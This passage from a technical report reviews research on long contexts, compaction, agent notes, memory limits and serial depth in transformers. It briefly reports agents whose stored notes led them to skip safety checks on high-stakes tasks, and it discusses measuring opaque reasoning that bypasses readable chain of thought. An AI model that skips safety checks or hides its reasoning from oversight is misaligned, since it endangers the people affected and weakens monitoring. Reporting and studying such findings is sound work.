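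Belcak and colleagues took a different approach to studying context length, keeping the questions and documents the same but reducing how much text the model had in context at once. In one condition, the model received the whole input. In the other, the input was stored in files, and the model searched them and read selected parts while the software kept its context short. Across seven benchmarks, including RULER and BABILong, selective reading changed Claude Opus 4.5's scores by −0.4 to +40.0 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by +1.0 to +30.9.

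These gains are too large to credit entirely to shorter contexts. Some of the inputs were longer than Opus 4.5's window of 200,000 tokens, so it could not have taken in the whole text. This limit hardly matters for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose window is 1.05 million tokens, but both models also gained tools. A model that can run programs can use them to find words without relying on attention and to count accurately. A cleaner experiment would give the model the same tools in both conditions.

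Other evidence favours keeping everything in context. *MINTEval* (2026) tests memory in long histories full of competing information. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, scored over 80% at recalling single facts when it had the full history in its context, far ahead of systems that relied on retrieval or separate memory software. It also had the highest score for combining facts, though by a smaller margin. This need not conflict with Belcak and colleagues' result, because in their experiment the model itself chose what to read next, whereas memory systems often select the text for it.

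Belcak and colleagues also found that the model's conversations stayed about the same length however long the documents were. The questions apparently required only a small part of the text. Much of the buyer's work may be similar, since she can approve an order using the current limit and perhaps the supplier's record. But some of what she learns depends on patterns over many months that nobody has asked her about. These benchmarks don't test that kind of learning, because they always supply the question.

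Longer work can go wrong in other ways. In 2025, Epoch AI described models that ran a simulated vending-machine business and sometimes lost large sums long before their context was full. It also noted that models could focus so much on mistakes from earlier in a conversation that users preferred to start a new one. In such cases the model gives too much weight to old material that it can easily find.

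### Does training at longer lengths solve the problem?

Amodei explained poor performance on long texts by saying that companies may train a model at one length and serve it at a longer one. Developers usually train a model on short texts first, because that is cheaper, and then extend it with relatively brief training on longer ones. If the mismatch is the whole problem, models extended in the same way should handle long texts about equally well.

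Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, tested this by training 26 models of 7 to 8 billion weights. Each read the same 140 billion tokens in the same order, then 10 billion more from texts of up to 64,000 tokens. The models differed in four design choices, all of which developers had already made in the well-known Llama, Qwen or Olmo models:

- whether attention heads share keys and values;
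- whether some layers see only a sliding window of 4,096 tokens;
- how the model rescales its numbers between steps, and in particular whether it brings queries and keys to a standard size before comparing them (a step called QK norm, which makes training more stable);
- whether the first stage of training used texts of 4,096 tokens or 8,192.

The researchers then tested the models on 32,000-token texts with HELMET, whose tasks include answering questions and learning from examples in the context. Scores ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Every model had trained on texts twice as long as those in the test, so a length mismatch can't explain the gap. Starting training on texts of 4,096 tokens rather than 8,192 lowered scores by only a point or two.

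The designs mattered much more, especially in combination. Adding sliding windows lowered the score by 1.1 points in a model whose heads had separate keys and values, but by an average of 9 points in models whose heads shared them. The number of the four design choices present in a model predicted its score better than anything else the researchers tried, and accounted for about two thirds of the variation. Ordinary tests on short texts gave almost no warning of these differences, because the 26 models scored nearly the same on them.

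More training on long texts improved every design but did not close the gaps between them. Bertsch and colleagues repeated the extension for three of the designs with 1 billion and 50 billion tokens. The worst design scored lower after 50 billion tokens than the Llama 3 design did after 1 billion. They also trained two designs for much longer in the first stage, on up to 2 trillion tokens, and the difference persisted. A different extension method produced the same ranking.

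This test isolates the effect of the layout unusually well. It is evidence that Amodei's explanation is incomplete, because the layout made a large difference that fifty times as much extension training didn't remove. The Llama 3 design, a standard one, was among the best of the 26, so the result doesn't show that ordinary language models can't use long contexts. The models were small and the texts short by 2026 standards, so the size of the effect at a million tokens is unknown.

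Bertsch and colleagues also didn't test texts longer than those in training, which is the case Amodei described. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) says that earlier work on using language models for retrieval had largely overlooked this case. Amodei could be right that the mismatch hurts performance when it occurs. OpenAI's progress on MRCR also fits his view that engineering would be enough, at least for finding information, but the company hasn't disclosed whether it changed the training, the layout or the amount of compute.

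Two of the harmful design choices, sharing keys and values and using sliding windows, also make the cache smaller. When Bertsch and colleagues gave the Llama design more sets of keys and values, its scores went up. Developers accept the weaker version because memory is expensive. Part of the architectural limit found in the experiment therefore comes from a shortage of compute.

Training on longer texts also takes more compute per token. Patel asked Amodei whether longer training texts would mean fewer of them for the same compute, and they would. In the 70-billion-weight example, each token in a million-token training text takes nearly ten times as many operations as a token in a text of 8,000, because the model has to process its relation to many more earlier tokens. The kinds of attention that need less compute would reduce this difference.

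Epoch AI also describes a delay that money can't remove. Suppose developers want to reward a model for handling a month's purchasing well. The model has to finish the month's work before anyone can grade a practice attempt. More chips allow more attempts in parallel, but researchers still have to wait for the results before deciding what to try next. If an attempt takes a week, they can run at most 52 rounds of attempts in a year.

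## Replacing long context with notes, summaries and retrieval

A model can also work on a long task with a short context. The harness saves a record of the work, clears most of it from the context and lets the model look up parts of it later. Sandlund lists Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI among the tools that already replace old history with summaries by default. If a model could learn as much from six months of work this way as it could with the whole record in context, the compute that long contexts require would matter much less.

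### How an agent works with a short context

The full procedure has five steps:

1. The model acts, for example by running a program or opening a file, and the harness adds the action and its result to the context.
2. The harness also saves both in a log outside the context.
3. When the context approaches a set limit, the model writes a summary of the work so far.
4. The harness starts a new context with the original task, the summary and often the last few actions.
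5. If the model later needs a detail that the summary left out, it searches the log and reads the relevant passage.

Steps 3 and 4 make up compaction. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, write the trigger as

$$C - |h_t| < T$$

where $C$ is the context limit, $|h_t|$ the length of the history after $t$ actions and $T$ a reserve. In one of their experiments the limit was 64,000 tokens and the reserve 10,240, so compaction began at roughly 54,000. The new context is

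$$\bar{h}_t = s \oplus S_t \oplus (z_{t-1}, z_t)$$

which joins the fixed instructions $s$, the summary $S_t$ and an exact copy of the last two actions and their results.

Many systems compact their context much earlier than they have to. According to *Slipstream* (2026), Anthropic recommends compacting at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some work and at 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex tasks. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that a summary removes 90–99% of the tokens and stays about the same length however much text the model summarizes. A longer history therefore loses a larger share of its detail.

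Belcak and colleagues found that the best summaries contained a nearly exact copy of the task, the agent's current activity and next steps, and any facts or file locations it would need later. Summaries that gave equal weight to everything that had happened worked poorly. For example, if an agent is halfway through comparing valve prices, its summary should include the deadline and the quotes still missing, but can leave out most of the emails.

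### Compacting often, and after every action

Belcak and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six sets of long tasks, including software repair, customer service and questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They compared a harness that kept the full history in context with one that compacted it at thresholds between 6,000 and 36,000 tokens. Compaction changed Opus 4.5's scores by −3.7 to +5.6 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by −3.3 to +4.4. Each model lost more than 2 points in at most five of its 22 combinations of task set and threshold.

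They also tried compacting after every action on two of the task sets, SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real software faults, and Terminal-Bench, which has 89 command-line tasks. The model then started each action with only the task and its latest summary.

| Test | Model | Full history | Best threshold | After every action | Median peak context, full history / every action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
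| SWE-bench Verified | Opus 4.5 | 70.0% | 74.8% | 70.2% | 32K / 8K |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 88.8% | 82.4% | 18K / 7K |
| Terminal-Bench | Opus 4.5 | 47.2% | 52.8% | 51.8% | 27K / 9K |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 88.8% | 84.3% | 17K / 8K |

The improvements are probably smaller than they look. The "best threshold" column reports the highest of four scores, and on Terminal-Bench a difference of 5.6 points is only five tasks. At the loosest threshold, both models finished at least half of the SWE-bench tasks without compacting, yet they scored 3.6 and 4.4 points higher than with full history. Chance may explain part of that gain. The more reliable result is that frequent compaction did little harm, and that even the extreme version lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's scores by only 2 to 3 points.

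Weaker models did not always perform well with a limit of 16,000 tokens. The open model Qwen 3 Coder Next's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 53.0% to 3.6%, mostly because it wrote so much that it had little room to make progress between summaries. MiniMax M2.7's score fell only from 72.6% to 67.8%.

### Short tasks, and files that remember

These results are limited evidence about months of work because the tasks were short. The median full history, shown in the last column of the table, was only 17,000 to 32,000 tokens, so a typical task would have fitted easily into either model's context anyway. A written record of the buyer's six months, at 12.5 million tokens, would be about 400 times as long as the largest of those medians. A model that compacted every 12,000 tokens, the tightest threshold in the coding tests, would write more than a thousand summaries in a row, compared with one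 or two for the typical coding task.

Information loss can build up over many summaries. If each summary has a 99% chance of keeping a particular fact, the fact has a 98% chance of surviving two summaries but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving a thousand.

Losing context also does unusually little harm in coding tasks, because the agent's changes to the program stay in its files. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They took software tasks that an agent had solved in all three of its attempts, stopped the work partway through and let the agent continue with neither its history nor a summary. When stopped three quarters of the way through, the agent finished 71.9% of the tasks if it kept the partly repaired program, but only 15.6% if it had to start again from the original program with the same number of actions left.

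The main experiment by Chen and colleagues was much harsher than Belcak and colleagues' tests. Twelve models each summarized the interrupted work in about a tenth of its original length. The same agent then continued from each summary, and was allowed no more actions than the successful attempt had needed from that point. It completed 56.7% of the 200 tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve. The strict limit on actions may explain some of the failures, since an agent with its full history might also need an extra step. The summaries were also very short, at about 230 tokens for software tasks interrupted a quarter of the way through, where the history averaged 2,300.

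The average obscures opposite effects on different tasks. When the interruption came later, success on software tasks rose from 64.0% to 86.1%, but on web research it fell from 52.9% to 34.6%. A researcher's findings exist only in the conversation, so a later summary has more to preserve. Belcak and colleagues' results fit this pattern, because the Wikipedia questions were the only task set on which both models lost accuracy at every threshold. Like research findings, much of what the buyer learns exists only in the conversation unless somebody writes it down.

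### Coin tosses and the searchable log

Belcak and colleagues use an example to show that a summary must sometimes fail. An agent has a tool that tosses a coin and reports the result. A fixed-length summary can hold only so many results, so it eventually has to leave some out. If someone then asks for the 700th toss, the agent may not know it. A better summary can't solve this, because random tosses have no pattern that would allow a shorter description.

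A log does solve it. If the harness writes every result to a file, the agent can open the file at line 700. The context stays short even as the file grows. The buyer does the same when she looks up a price quoted in March instead of memorising every quote.

Belcak and colleagues support this argument with selective-reading experiments, in which models used ordinary text-search commands and could read at most 8,000 characters at a time. For example, one agent translating a sentence from the Kalamang language searched a grammar of about a million characters for a word from the sentence, then read 36 lines around a match.

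Such a search works well when the question contains the right word. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) found that the same condition applies to retrieval inside the network. He extended two older open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, without changing their weights. His software keeps the last 8,192 tokens in place and moves the keys and values of all earlier tokens to the computer's ordinary memory, with an index of unusual words. Before the model processes a question, the software looks up the question's unusual words and loads the stored sentences that contain them into a fixed space of 16,384 tokens.

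With this addition, the models found a code hidden in up to a million tokens of text at least 99% of the time. On questions that required two linked facts, Llama scored 92 out of 100, the same as with ordinary attention over the whole text, but Mistral's score fell from 91 to 66. When a question described a passage without using its words, the models answered 95% of the time if the passage was near, but 0–16% of the time if it was 32,000 or more tokens away. This also happened with ordinary attention, and in a model with 70 billion weights, so a longer context would not have helped these models. A model would find the old message if the question named the valve supplier, but might miss it if the question mentioned only "the firm that let us down in spring".

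### Training models to manage their own context

Developers trained most existing models on tasks that fit into one context, so these models have had little practice deciding what to keep. Li and colleagues showed how much this skill matters by changing only the model that wrote an agent's summaries. The agent's score on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%.

They then trained models to act and summarize together, rewarding both when the task succeeded. This raised GLM-4.5-Air's score by 6.6 points, to 66.4%, and the developers of the larger GLM-5.2 adopted the method. The baseline was the model before this training, so some of the improvement may come from extra programming practice.

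A single reward at the end gives little information about which summary helped. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, added a more direct signal. After a compaction, they compare the model's probabilities for each next token with those it would have given if it still had the full history:

$$D = \sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{h}, y_{<j}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid h, y_{<j})\big)$$

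Here $h$ is the full history, $\tilde{h}$ is the compacted history and $y_{<j}$ is the text since the compaction. The function $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. $D$ is zero if the model behaves as it would have with the full history. Training rewards summaries that keep $D$ low and also pushes the model's later actions towards those it would have taken with the full history.

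Jiang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-4B, a small model.

| Training | Context | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128K, full history | 49.2% | 49.8% |
| None | 32K, compaction | 40.7% | 45.8% |
| Reward for success only | 128K, full history | 63.8% | 55.5% |
| Reward for success only | 32K, compaction | 58.2% | 46.8% |
| RECAP | 32K, compaction | 62.8% | 51.1% |

On web research, compaction lowered the untrained model's score by 8.5 points. After RECAP training, it scored 1 point below a model trained and tested with four times the context. On software repair, the gap after training was 4.4 points, about the same as before. Each task allowed at most three compactions, so the experiment provides little evidence about performance after a thousand.

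Sandlund trained a small model to divide up a long text instead of summarizing its own work. The model can read a chunk or start a fresh copy of itself on part of the problem, and each copy has a limit of 8,000 tokens. For example, to find out which suppliers had become less punctual, the model could have each copy count late deliveries in one part of the record and pass its totals up to be added together. On OOLONG, the test of combining information on which GPT-5.4 got worse with length, the small model scored 47.0% at 320,000 tokens, and GPT-5.4 scored 47.9% with the whole text in context. At 160,000 tokens the small model was 9 points behind, though a gap of that size could be due to chance.

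Models without this training used the same tools badly. Claude Opus 4.6 created so many copies of itself that it used up $300 on a 100-question test, and then overcounted. The trained model also accumulated mistakes as it merged more partial answers. Its score for finding the most common words in a text fell from 100% at 10,000 tokens to 18% at 320,000.

### How written memory fails

Notes go out of date, and ordinary search doesn't distinguish old notes from current ones. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) stored successive versions of 892 real facts, such as which team an athlete played for, and asked for the current one. A standard search by similarity of meaning ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the questions, because old and new statements match the question equally well.

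Choosing the newer of the two best matches put the current fact first 92.5% of the time, but the model could still read the old statement. Murshed compared two systems that returned the same first statement for every query, one of which also returned outdated versions. When the statements had no dates, the outdated versions lowered accuracy by 29.5 points for one of the models reading the results and by 65.6 points for the other.

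Overwriting the old note avoids this, but only if the software matches both notes to the same fact. A system that matched exact names put the current fact first 97% of the time when every statement used the full name, but 17% of the time when later statements used short forms such as a surname. Matching names approximately, in both the question and the notes, raised the 17% to 83%.

Finding the new fact is only part of correcting what a model knows. *STALE* (2026) reports tests on 400 situations in which new information implicitly invalidates an old memory. Models sometimes recognised that a memory was outdated but did not act on the new information, and they had particular trouble when one change made other memories wrong. The purchasing model has this problem if its notes include the new €8,000 limit but also the old advice to send €6,000 orders two days early.

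Models also apply notes where they aren't relevant. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes how Kimi K2.5 kept mentioning a note about apples in unrelated conversations, while Claude ignored the note. *The Memory Trap* (2026) reports a more serious case, in which notes from routine chores led agents to skip safety checks in unrelated tasks with much higher stakes.

The risk grows with the number of notes. The essay describes a hypothetical model with a million-token window that reserves half of it for the current task and writes 1,000 tokens of permanent notes after each of ten tasks a day. The notes fill the other half in 50 days, less than halfway through the buyer's 125 days. The author expects most notes to be much shorter and to point to documents that the model can open when necessary.

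Rewriting notes to save space causes a different problem. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 puzzles it could already solve without notes. The model revised its written lessons after each puzzle, with the correct solution available every time. After ten rounds, its accuracy on the same puzzles had fallen from 100% to about 53%. When it wrote the lessons in one pass over all the puzzles, its accuracy stayed at 100%.

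Zhang and colleagues then changed what the model could do at each update in a longer series of puzzles.

| How GPT-5.4 updated its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only added lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons, without rewriting any | 64.0% |
| Only added lessons, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Kept the original records and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

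Rewriting did the most damage, and when a model saw earlier lessons while writing new ones, it repeated their mistakes. Stronger models had the same problem. When GPT-5.5 managed its own notes, its accuracy rose from 78% without notes to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% by step 400. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, which was still better than without notes. The original records worked best here, much as plain context was competitive with memory software on Continual Learning Bench, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the records can't grow forever.

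A summary can also make a guess look like a fact. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes agents that could not tell, after compaction, whether a statement came from their surroundings or from their own earlier plan. Most of the 29 summary prompts in that study contain instructions to record decisions and next steps, which Belcak and colleagues also recommend. Removing unsupported statements made agents more reliable in all four settings tested, so a good summary probably needs to keep plans but label them as plans.

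Some knowledge may be hard to write down, as Patel argued with his saxophone example. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues' puzzles. The model solved 86% of them when its context contained solutions to similar puzzles written as program code, but 66% when those solutions were in ordinary language. The ordinary-language versions lost something useful, but code is also text, and solving a puzzle is very different from recognizing a macrophage as a biologist does.

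### What a better harness accounts for

The puzzle experiment is a fairly clean version of the training and harness test. GPT-5.4 had the same weights and experience in every row of the table, but its accuracy varied by 33 points depending on how it stored that experience. Original records are longer than short lessons, but length alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because padding the input to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than 4 points. Part of the shortfall therefore comes from the harness, and developers can reduce that part with the models and computers they already have.

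Belcak and colleagues' results weaken the argument that models need longer contexts for tasks where progress is saved in files. The results don't measure learning across tasks, because the models started each task without experience of the others. The training experiments show that models can get better at choosing what to keep, so some failures blamed on short contexts come from a lack of training.

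None of this shows how much of the buyer's advantage in June would remain if the model had excellent notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that notes will give a model the right information but won't make it more capable, and that new abilities will come when a company releases its next model. If the buyer's advantage consists mostly of facts, dates and procedures, a good harness could supply nearly all of it. If it consists of judgement that she can't put into words, the model would need another way to retain it, most obviously by changing its weights.

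## What can be proved about memory size and network depth

Experiments with notes and summaries can show that a particular system falls short, but a proof can rule out a whole architecture. Researchers have proved limits on how much a model can recall from a memory of fixed size and on how much reasoning it can do in one forward pass. In March 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes used the limit on reasoning to argue that a model with frozen weights can't learn a truly new field from its context.

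### Counting bits

*The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (Zhou, 2026) proves that no model can combine constant work per token, constant-size memory, and recall that grows in proportion to the length of the text. To measure recall, Zhou imagines a text with $n$ pairs, such as product codes and prices, scattered among filler. At the end the model receives one of the codes and has to give its price. The prices are random, so the model can't work one out from the others.

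The proof counts bits. Suppose the model carries forward a memory of $q$ bits. That memory can't hold more than $q$ bits of information about the prices, however cleverly the model encodes them. If each price is a random token from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, it contains $\log_2 V$ bits. A model that answers correctly with probability $1-\varepsilon$ can manage with a little less, but a standard result called Fano's inequality shows that it still needs at least $(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 V - 1$ bits per price. The prices are independent, so they can't share storage, and $n$ of them need $n$ times as much:

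$$n\,[(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 V - 1] \le q \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \le \frac{q}{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 V - 1}$$

The right-hand side doesn't include the length of the text, so the number of facts the model can recall stays below a fixed limit however long the text gets.

Take a memory of a billion bits (125 megabytes) and a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, slightly more than Llama 3's. Each random token contains 17 bits, so the memory can hold at most

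$$\frac{10^9}{17} \approx 59 \text{ million tokens}$$

without errors. If one answer in ten may be wrong, Zhou's formula allows about 70 million. Ordinary text is more predictable than random tokens, so the same memory could hold more of it.

The proof doesn't depend on the amount of work per token, so a model with a fixed memory can't achieve growing recall even if it computes for a year over every token. Zhou's example of a model that combines fixed memory with growing recall rereads the whole text from outside storage for each question. Zhou doesn't count that storage as memory, but elsewhere does count an external database. If outside storage always counts as memory, the triangle reduces to a conflict between fixed memory and growing recall. An agent that keeps a short context and searches a log avoids the conflict because the log grows, as in the example of the 700th coin toss.

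### What the recall limit explains

Zhou writes that nobody had formally proved such a limit, but Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, had already proved nearly the same thing for copying. They compare the number of possible texts with the number of states a fixed memory can be in. With $D$ possible tokens there are $D^L$ texts of length $L$. Once the model has finished reading, its output depends only on the state of its memory, so if that memory has $|S|$ possible states, it can copy at most $|S|$ of the texts correctly. Its error rate on random texts is therefore at least

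$$1 - \frac{|S|}{D^L}$$

In their example, a memory of 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each has room for about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Zhou's method gives a similar result, since 32,000 bits divided by 15.6 bits per token is about 2,050.

The same paper proves that a transformer with only two layers can copy very long random texts, because its KV cache grows as it reads. The model finds where the last few tokens occurred before and outputs whatever came next. This works as long as no short sequence occurs twice in the original text.

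In practice, fixed-state models fail long before they run out of memory. Jelassi and colleagues trained models of about 160 million weights to copy strings of up to 300 letters. A random string of 300 letters contains only about 1,400 bits, yet the transformer learned the task from a hundredth of the examples that Mamba, a fixed-state design, needed. When models trained on strings of up to 50 tokens were tested on longer ones, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost at once, while the transformers' declined gradually. Larger, pretrained Mamba models were also worse than transformers of similar size at looking up numbers in a phone book, even though they were better at predicting ordinary text.

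Zhou's experiments used tiny two-layer models and 32-token texts. Mamba and a refined form of linear attention both had 65,536 bits of memory, but Mamba reliably recalled only one pair, while the linear attention model recalled nine. Giving Mamba four times the memory didn't help. Every fixed-state model in the tests used less than 0.1% of the theoretical ceiling, so these experiments don't confirm it. They suggest that, at these sizes, how a model learns to use its memory matters far more than how many bits it has.

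The limit doesn't apply to an ordinary transformer while its text fits in the context window. In the earlier example of a model with 70 billion weights, the cache uses 2.6 million bits per token, so a billion bits would hold the cache for only about 380 tokens. That is far more than the 17 bits needed to store each token, but it lets attention find any token in the text. The limit applies to designs that replace every growing cache with one of fixed size, which may be why popular models keep some full-attention layers.

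This limit also applies to models that learn by changing their weights. Zhou classifies Google's Titans as a fixed-state model because its memory module has a fixed number of weights, each with a fixed number of bits. A developer who retrained an entire model every night would face the same kind of limit, but a much higher one.

The same kind of limit applies to people. Landauer estimated that a person remembers a billion bits over a lifetime, the figure used in the worked example. If he was right, nobody could recall more than about 59 million random tokens. Larger estimates based on synapses raise the limit but don't remove it. Because the limit applies to brains as well as models, it can't by itself explain why people learn more on the job than models do.

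This limit would not matter over six months either. Storing the 12.5 million tokens of the factory buyer's text and thoughts word for word would take about 210 million bits, even if every token were random. Patel's figure of 100 million tokens would take 1.7 billion bits, or about 210 megabytes. At these lengths a larger memory removes the limit, so the constraint is budget. Architecture becomes the constraint only for a system that has to recall an ever-growing record exactly, which people don't do without writing things down.

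### How far one forward pass can get

Within a forward pass, information moves only upwards through the layers. At layer 40, each position can use what layer 39 computed there and at earlier positions, but nothing from layer 41. The number of layers therefore limits serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another. A longer context gives the model more to process in parallel but does not increase serial depth.

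Suppose somebody lines up five different cups and reads out a long list of swaps. A person would find the final order by updating the line-up after each swap. A model that has to answer immediately can't work through the swaps one at a time if there are more swaps than layers. If it can write down the order after each swap, each forward pass has to handle only one swap.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) turns this intuition into theorems by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. AC⁰ is the class of problems that these circuits can solve with a reasonable number of gates and a fixed number of layers, however long the input. TC⁰ is a larger class, whose circuits may also use gates that take a majority vote. The table gives the results for a transformer with a fixed number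 of layers.

| Written steps before the answer | Precision of the model's numbers | What the model can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | Grows slowly with input length | At most TC⁰ |
| None | Fixed | At most AC⁰ |
| Proportional to the logarithm of input length | Fixed | Still at most AC⁰ |
| Proportional to input length | Fixed | Includes tracking the order of five cups |
| $T$ steps | Fixed | Anything a circuit of $T$ gates can compute |

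In this theory, therefore, a few written steps add nothing, but the limit of depth disappears when there are enough of them. The positive results require the lists of numbers inside the model to grow with the logarithm of the input length. This is a mild condition, since the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20 and Llama 3 70B uses lists of 8,192 numbers. Some of the negative results depend on unproved assumptions. For example, tracking five cups is provably outside AC⁰, but its exclusion from TC⁰ is a conjecture. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes newer limits for multi-layer transformers that don't depend on such conjectures. These limits depend on the number of attention heads, their width and the precision of their numbers.

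Li and colleagues also trained small transformers with and without written steps. Adding up numbers and taking the remainder, which a shallow network can do in parallel, needed little depth. On three harder tasks, including a version of the cup problem, models without written steps needed many layers or failed. Models that wrote out their steps needed only a small number of layers to succeed.

These theorems describe inputs that grow without limit, so they don't rule out an 80-layer model tracking a long but finite series of swaps. It could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and get through 1,000 swaps in ten rounds. Other tasks appear to have no such shortcut. If the model has to square a number, take the remainder after dividing by another number, and repeat with the result, researchers believe each round can't start until the previous one is finished.

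Serial depth within a pass has grown slowly. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) gives a way to calculate an upper bound on the longest chain of computation that never passes through readable text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure and finds that depth in open models mostly follows the number of layers. It quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Additional compute has mostly gone into wider models, more training and longer written reasoning.

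A new architecture could change depth much faster. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares Google's Gemma 4 26B with a related model that revises its text over many rounds. The upper bound on depth, counted in individual operations, is 21,235 for Gemma and 608,016 for the other model if its intermediate drafts don't count as readable text. The second bound is 28.6 times the first, but this doesn't show that the model learns any better.

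### Learning as a serial process

Depth matters for learning because learning often proceeds by correction: make a guess, see how wrong it is, adjust it and try again. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) proves a result about a simple case. A model sees $n$ examples, each with a list of $d$ numbers $x_i$ and a result $y_i$, and has to find the weights $w$ that turn one into the other. A purchasing model might estimate in this way how a supplier's delays depend on the size of an order and the time of year. Gradient descent, the method developers use to train networks, improves a guess $w_k$ by

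$$w_{k+1} = w_k + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - w_k \cdot x_i)\,x_i$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the correction. Starting from zero, the first step gives $w_1 = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$. The paper proves that the best one-layer transformer of a simplified kind computes exactly this first step and can't recover the right weights. If it can write down intermediate guesses and read them again, it can take many steps and come very close to the right answer.

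This supports the view that written reasoning can replace changes to the weights. But the transformer in the proof writes each guess as a list of exact numbers, while a language model has to write tokens, which hold much less information. In Llama 3 70B, each position holds 8,192 16-bit numbers internally, or about 131,000 bits, but the token it produces contains at most 17 bits.

### Byrnes's argument

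Byrnes gives the example of a program that learns the video game Breakout by playing it. The program starts by moving at random and improves over a million rounds of play by changing its weights. Suppose developers train a transformer to predict the program's moves throughout its training, then freeze the transformer. Byrnes expects the transformer to imitate play at the skill levels in its training data, but not to go on improving for another ten million moves as the original program might. To keep improving, the transformer would have to reproduce in its temporary activations what another learning algorithm does by changing its weights millions of times. He thinks the only practical way to find out what such an algorithm would learn is to run it.

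He applies the same reasoning to people. No set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert, because the expert has spent 20 years acquiring new ways of thinking as well as facts. Byrnes accepts that in-context learning can imitate a few updates to the weights. He thinks a model might match what people learn in a minute, but doubts that it could match what they learn over years.

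His clearest example is a thought experiment. Train a language model on text from which someone has removed linear algebra and everything that depends on it. Then put linear algebra textbooks in its context and ask hard questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, for the following reasons:

1. The concepts depend on one another. Eigenvectors make no sense without matrix multiplication, which makes no sense without matrices, so a reader has to understand them in order.
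2. In a forward pass, each layer can build only on the layers below it. The number of layers therefore limits how many new concepts the model can build on top of one another.
3. The weights don't change between passes. When the model produces its next token, the textbook is as unfamiliar as it was for the previous one.
4. Written reasoning doesn't help, because it is only more text in the context. The model has to understand its own explanation of a matrix within one pass, just as it has to understand the textbook's.

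A student with the same books would also start out confused. After some weeks her brain would have changed, and she would understand pages that had meant nothing to her. Byrnes adds that her notes would do little for her earlier self, who would still need those weeks. Patel makes a similar argument about the saxophone, but Byrnes applies it to a subject that people have written down in great detail.

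His argument depends on frozen weights, so in this report's terms he blames architecture in the broad sense. He sets aside whether a system that repeatedly retrained itself would work. He doesn't claim that language models are unintelligent, since training has already given them a working grasp of the concepts most tasks require.

Byrnes cites some indirect evidence. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, models get confused by unusual private code, and his impression is that mathematicians agree models haven't come up with useful new concepts. The mathematical evidence has since weakened. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (科技日报 [Science and Technology Daily], 2026) reports that AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős in May. According to the article, Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT called the refutation a genuine conceptual advance that introduced some small new abstractions,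 though it also drew on existing ideas.

### Can generated text carry understanding forward?

One critic replied that generated text removes the limit on depth. The model can write down a conclusion reached in the last layers of one pass, and the first layers of the next pass can read it. Training with reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations suited to its early layers, notice when one has failed, and try another. The critic agreed that current models are bad at this and that it might be very inefficient.

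The theorems support the critic's view of what is possible. With enough written steps, a transformer can carry out any computation of a given size, including running another learning algorithm, so no proof rules out Byrnes's experiment. Byrnes concedes this, but says that a model could carry out such a computation without understanding it, and that no realistic model would carry it out. This last claim is a prediction about what training produces, which the theorems don't cover.

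The amount of text a model has to write could still be a serious obstacle. Suppose the definition of every new concept uses two others. To replace a concept ten levels up with familiar words, a model would have to write out $2^{10}$ terms, or about 1,000. At 20 levels, it would have to write about a million. A good explanation avoids most of this by leaving out what the problem doesn't need. A student who has learned the lower levels doesn't need to expand them at all.

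The critic also argued that the KV cache can act like updated weights. After the model has written an explanation of matrices, the stored keys and values contain a representation of the idea, which later passes can consult. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, give this a mathematical form. Let $a$ be the output of attention for the current token without the earlier context, $a + \Delta$ the output with it, and $W$ the first block of MLP weights. Then

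$$W(a + \Delta) = (W + \Delta W)\,a, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{(W\Delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

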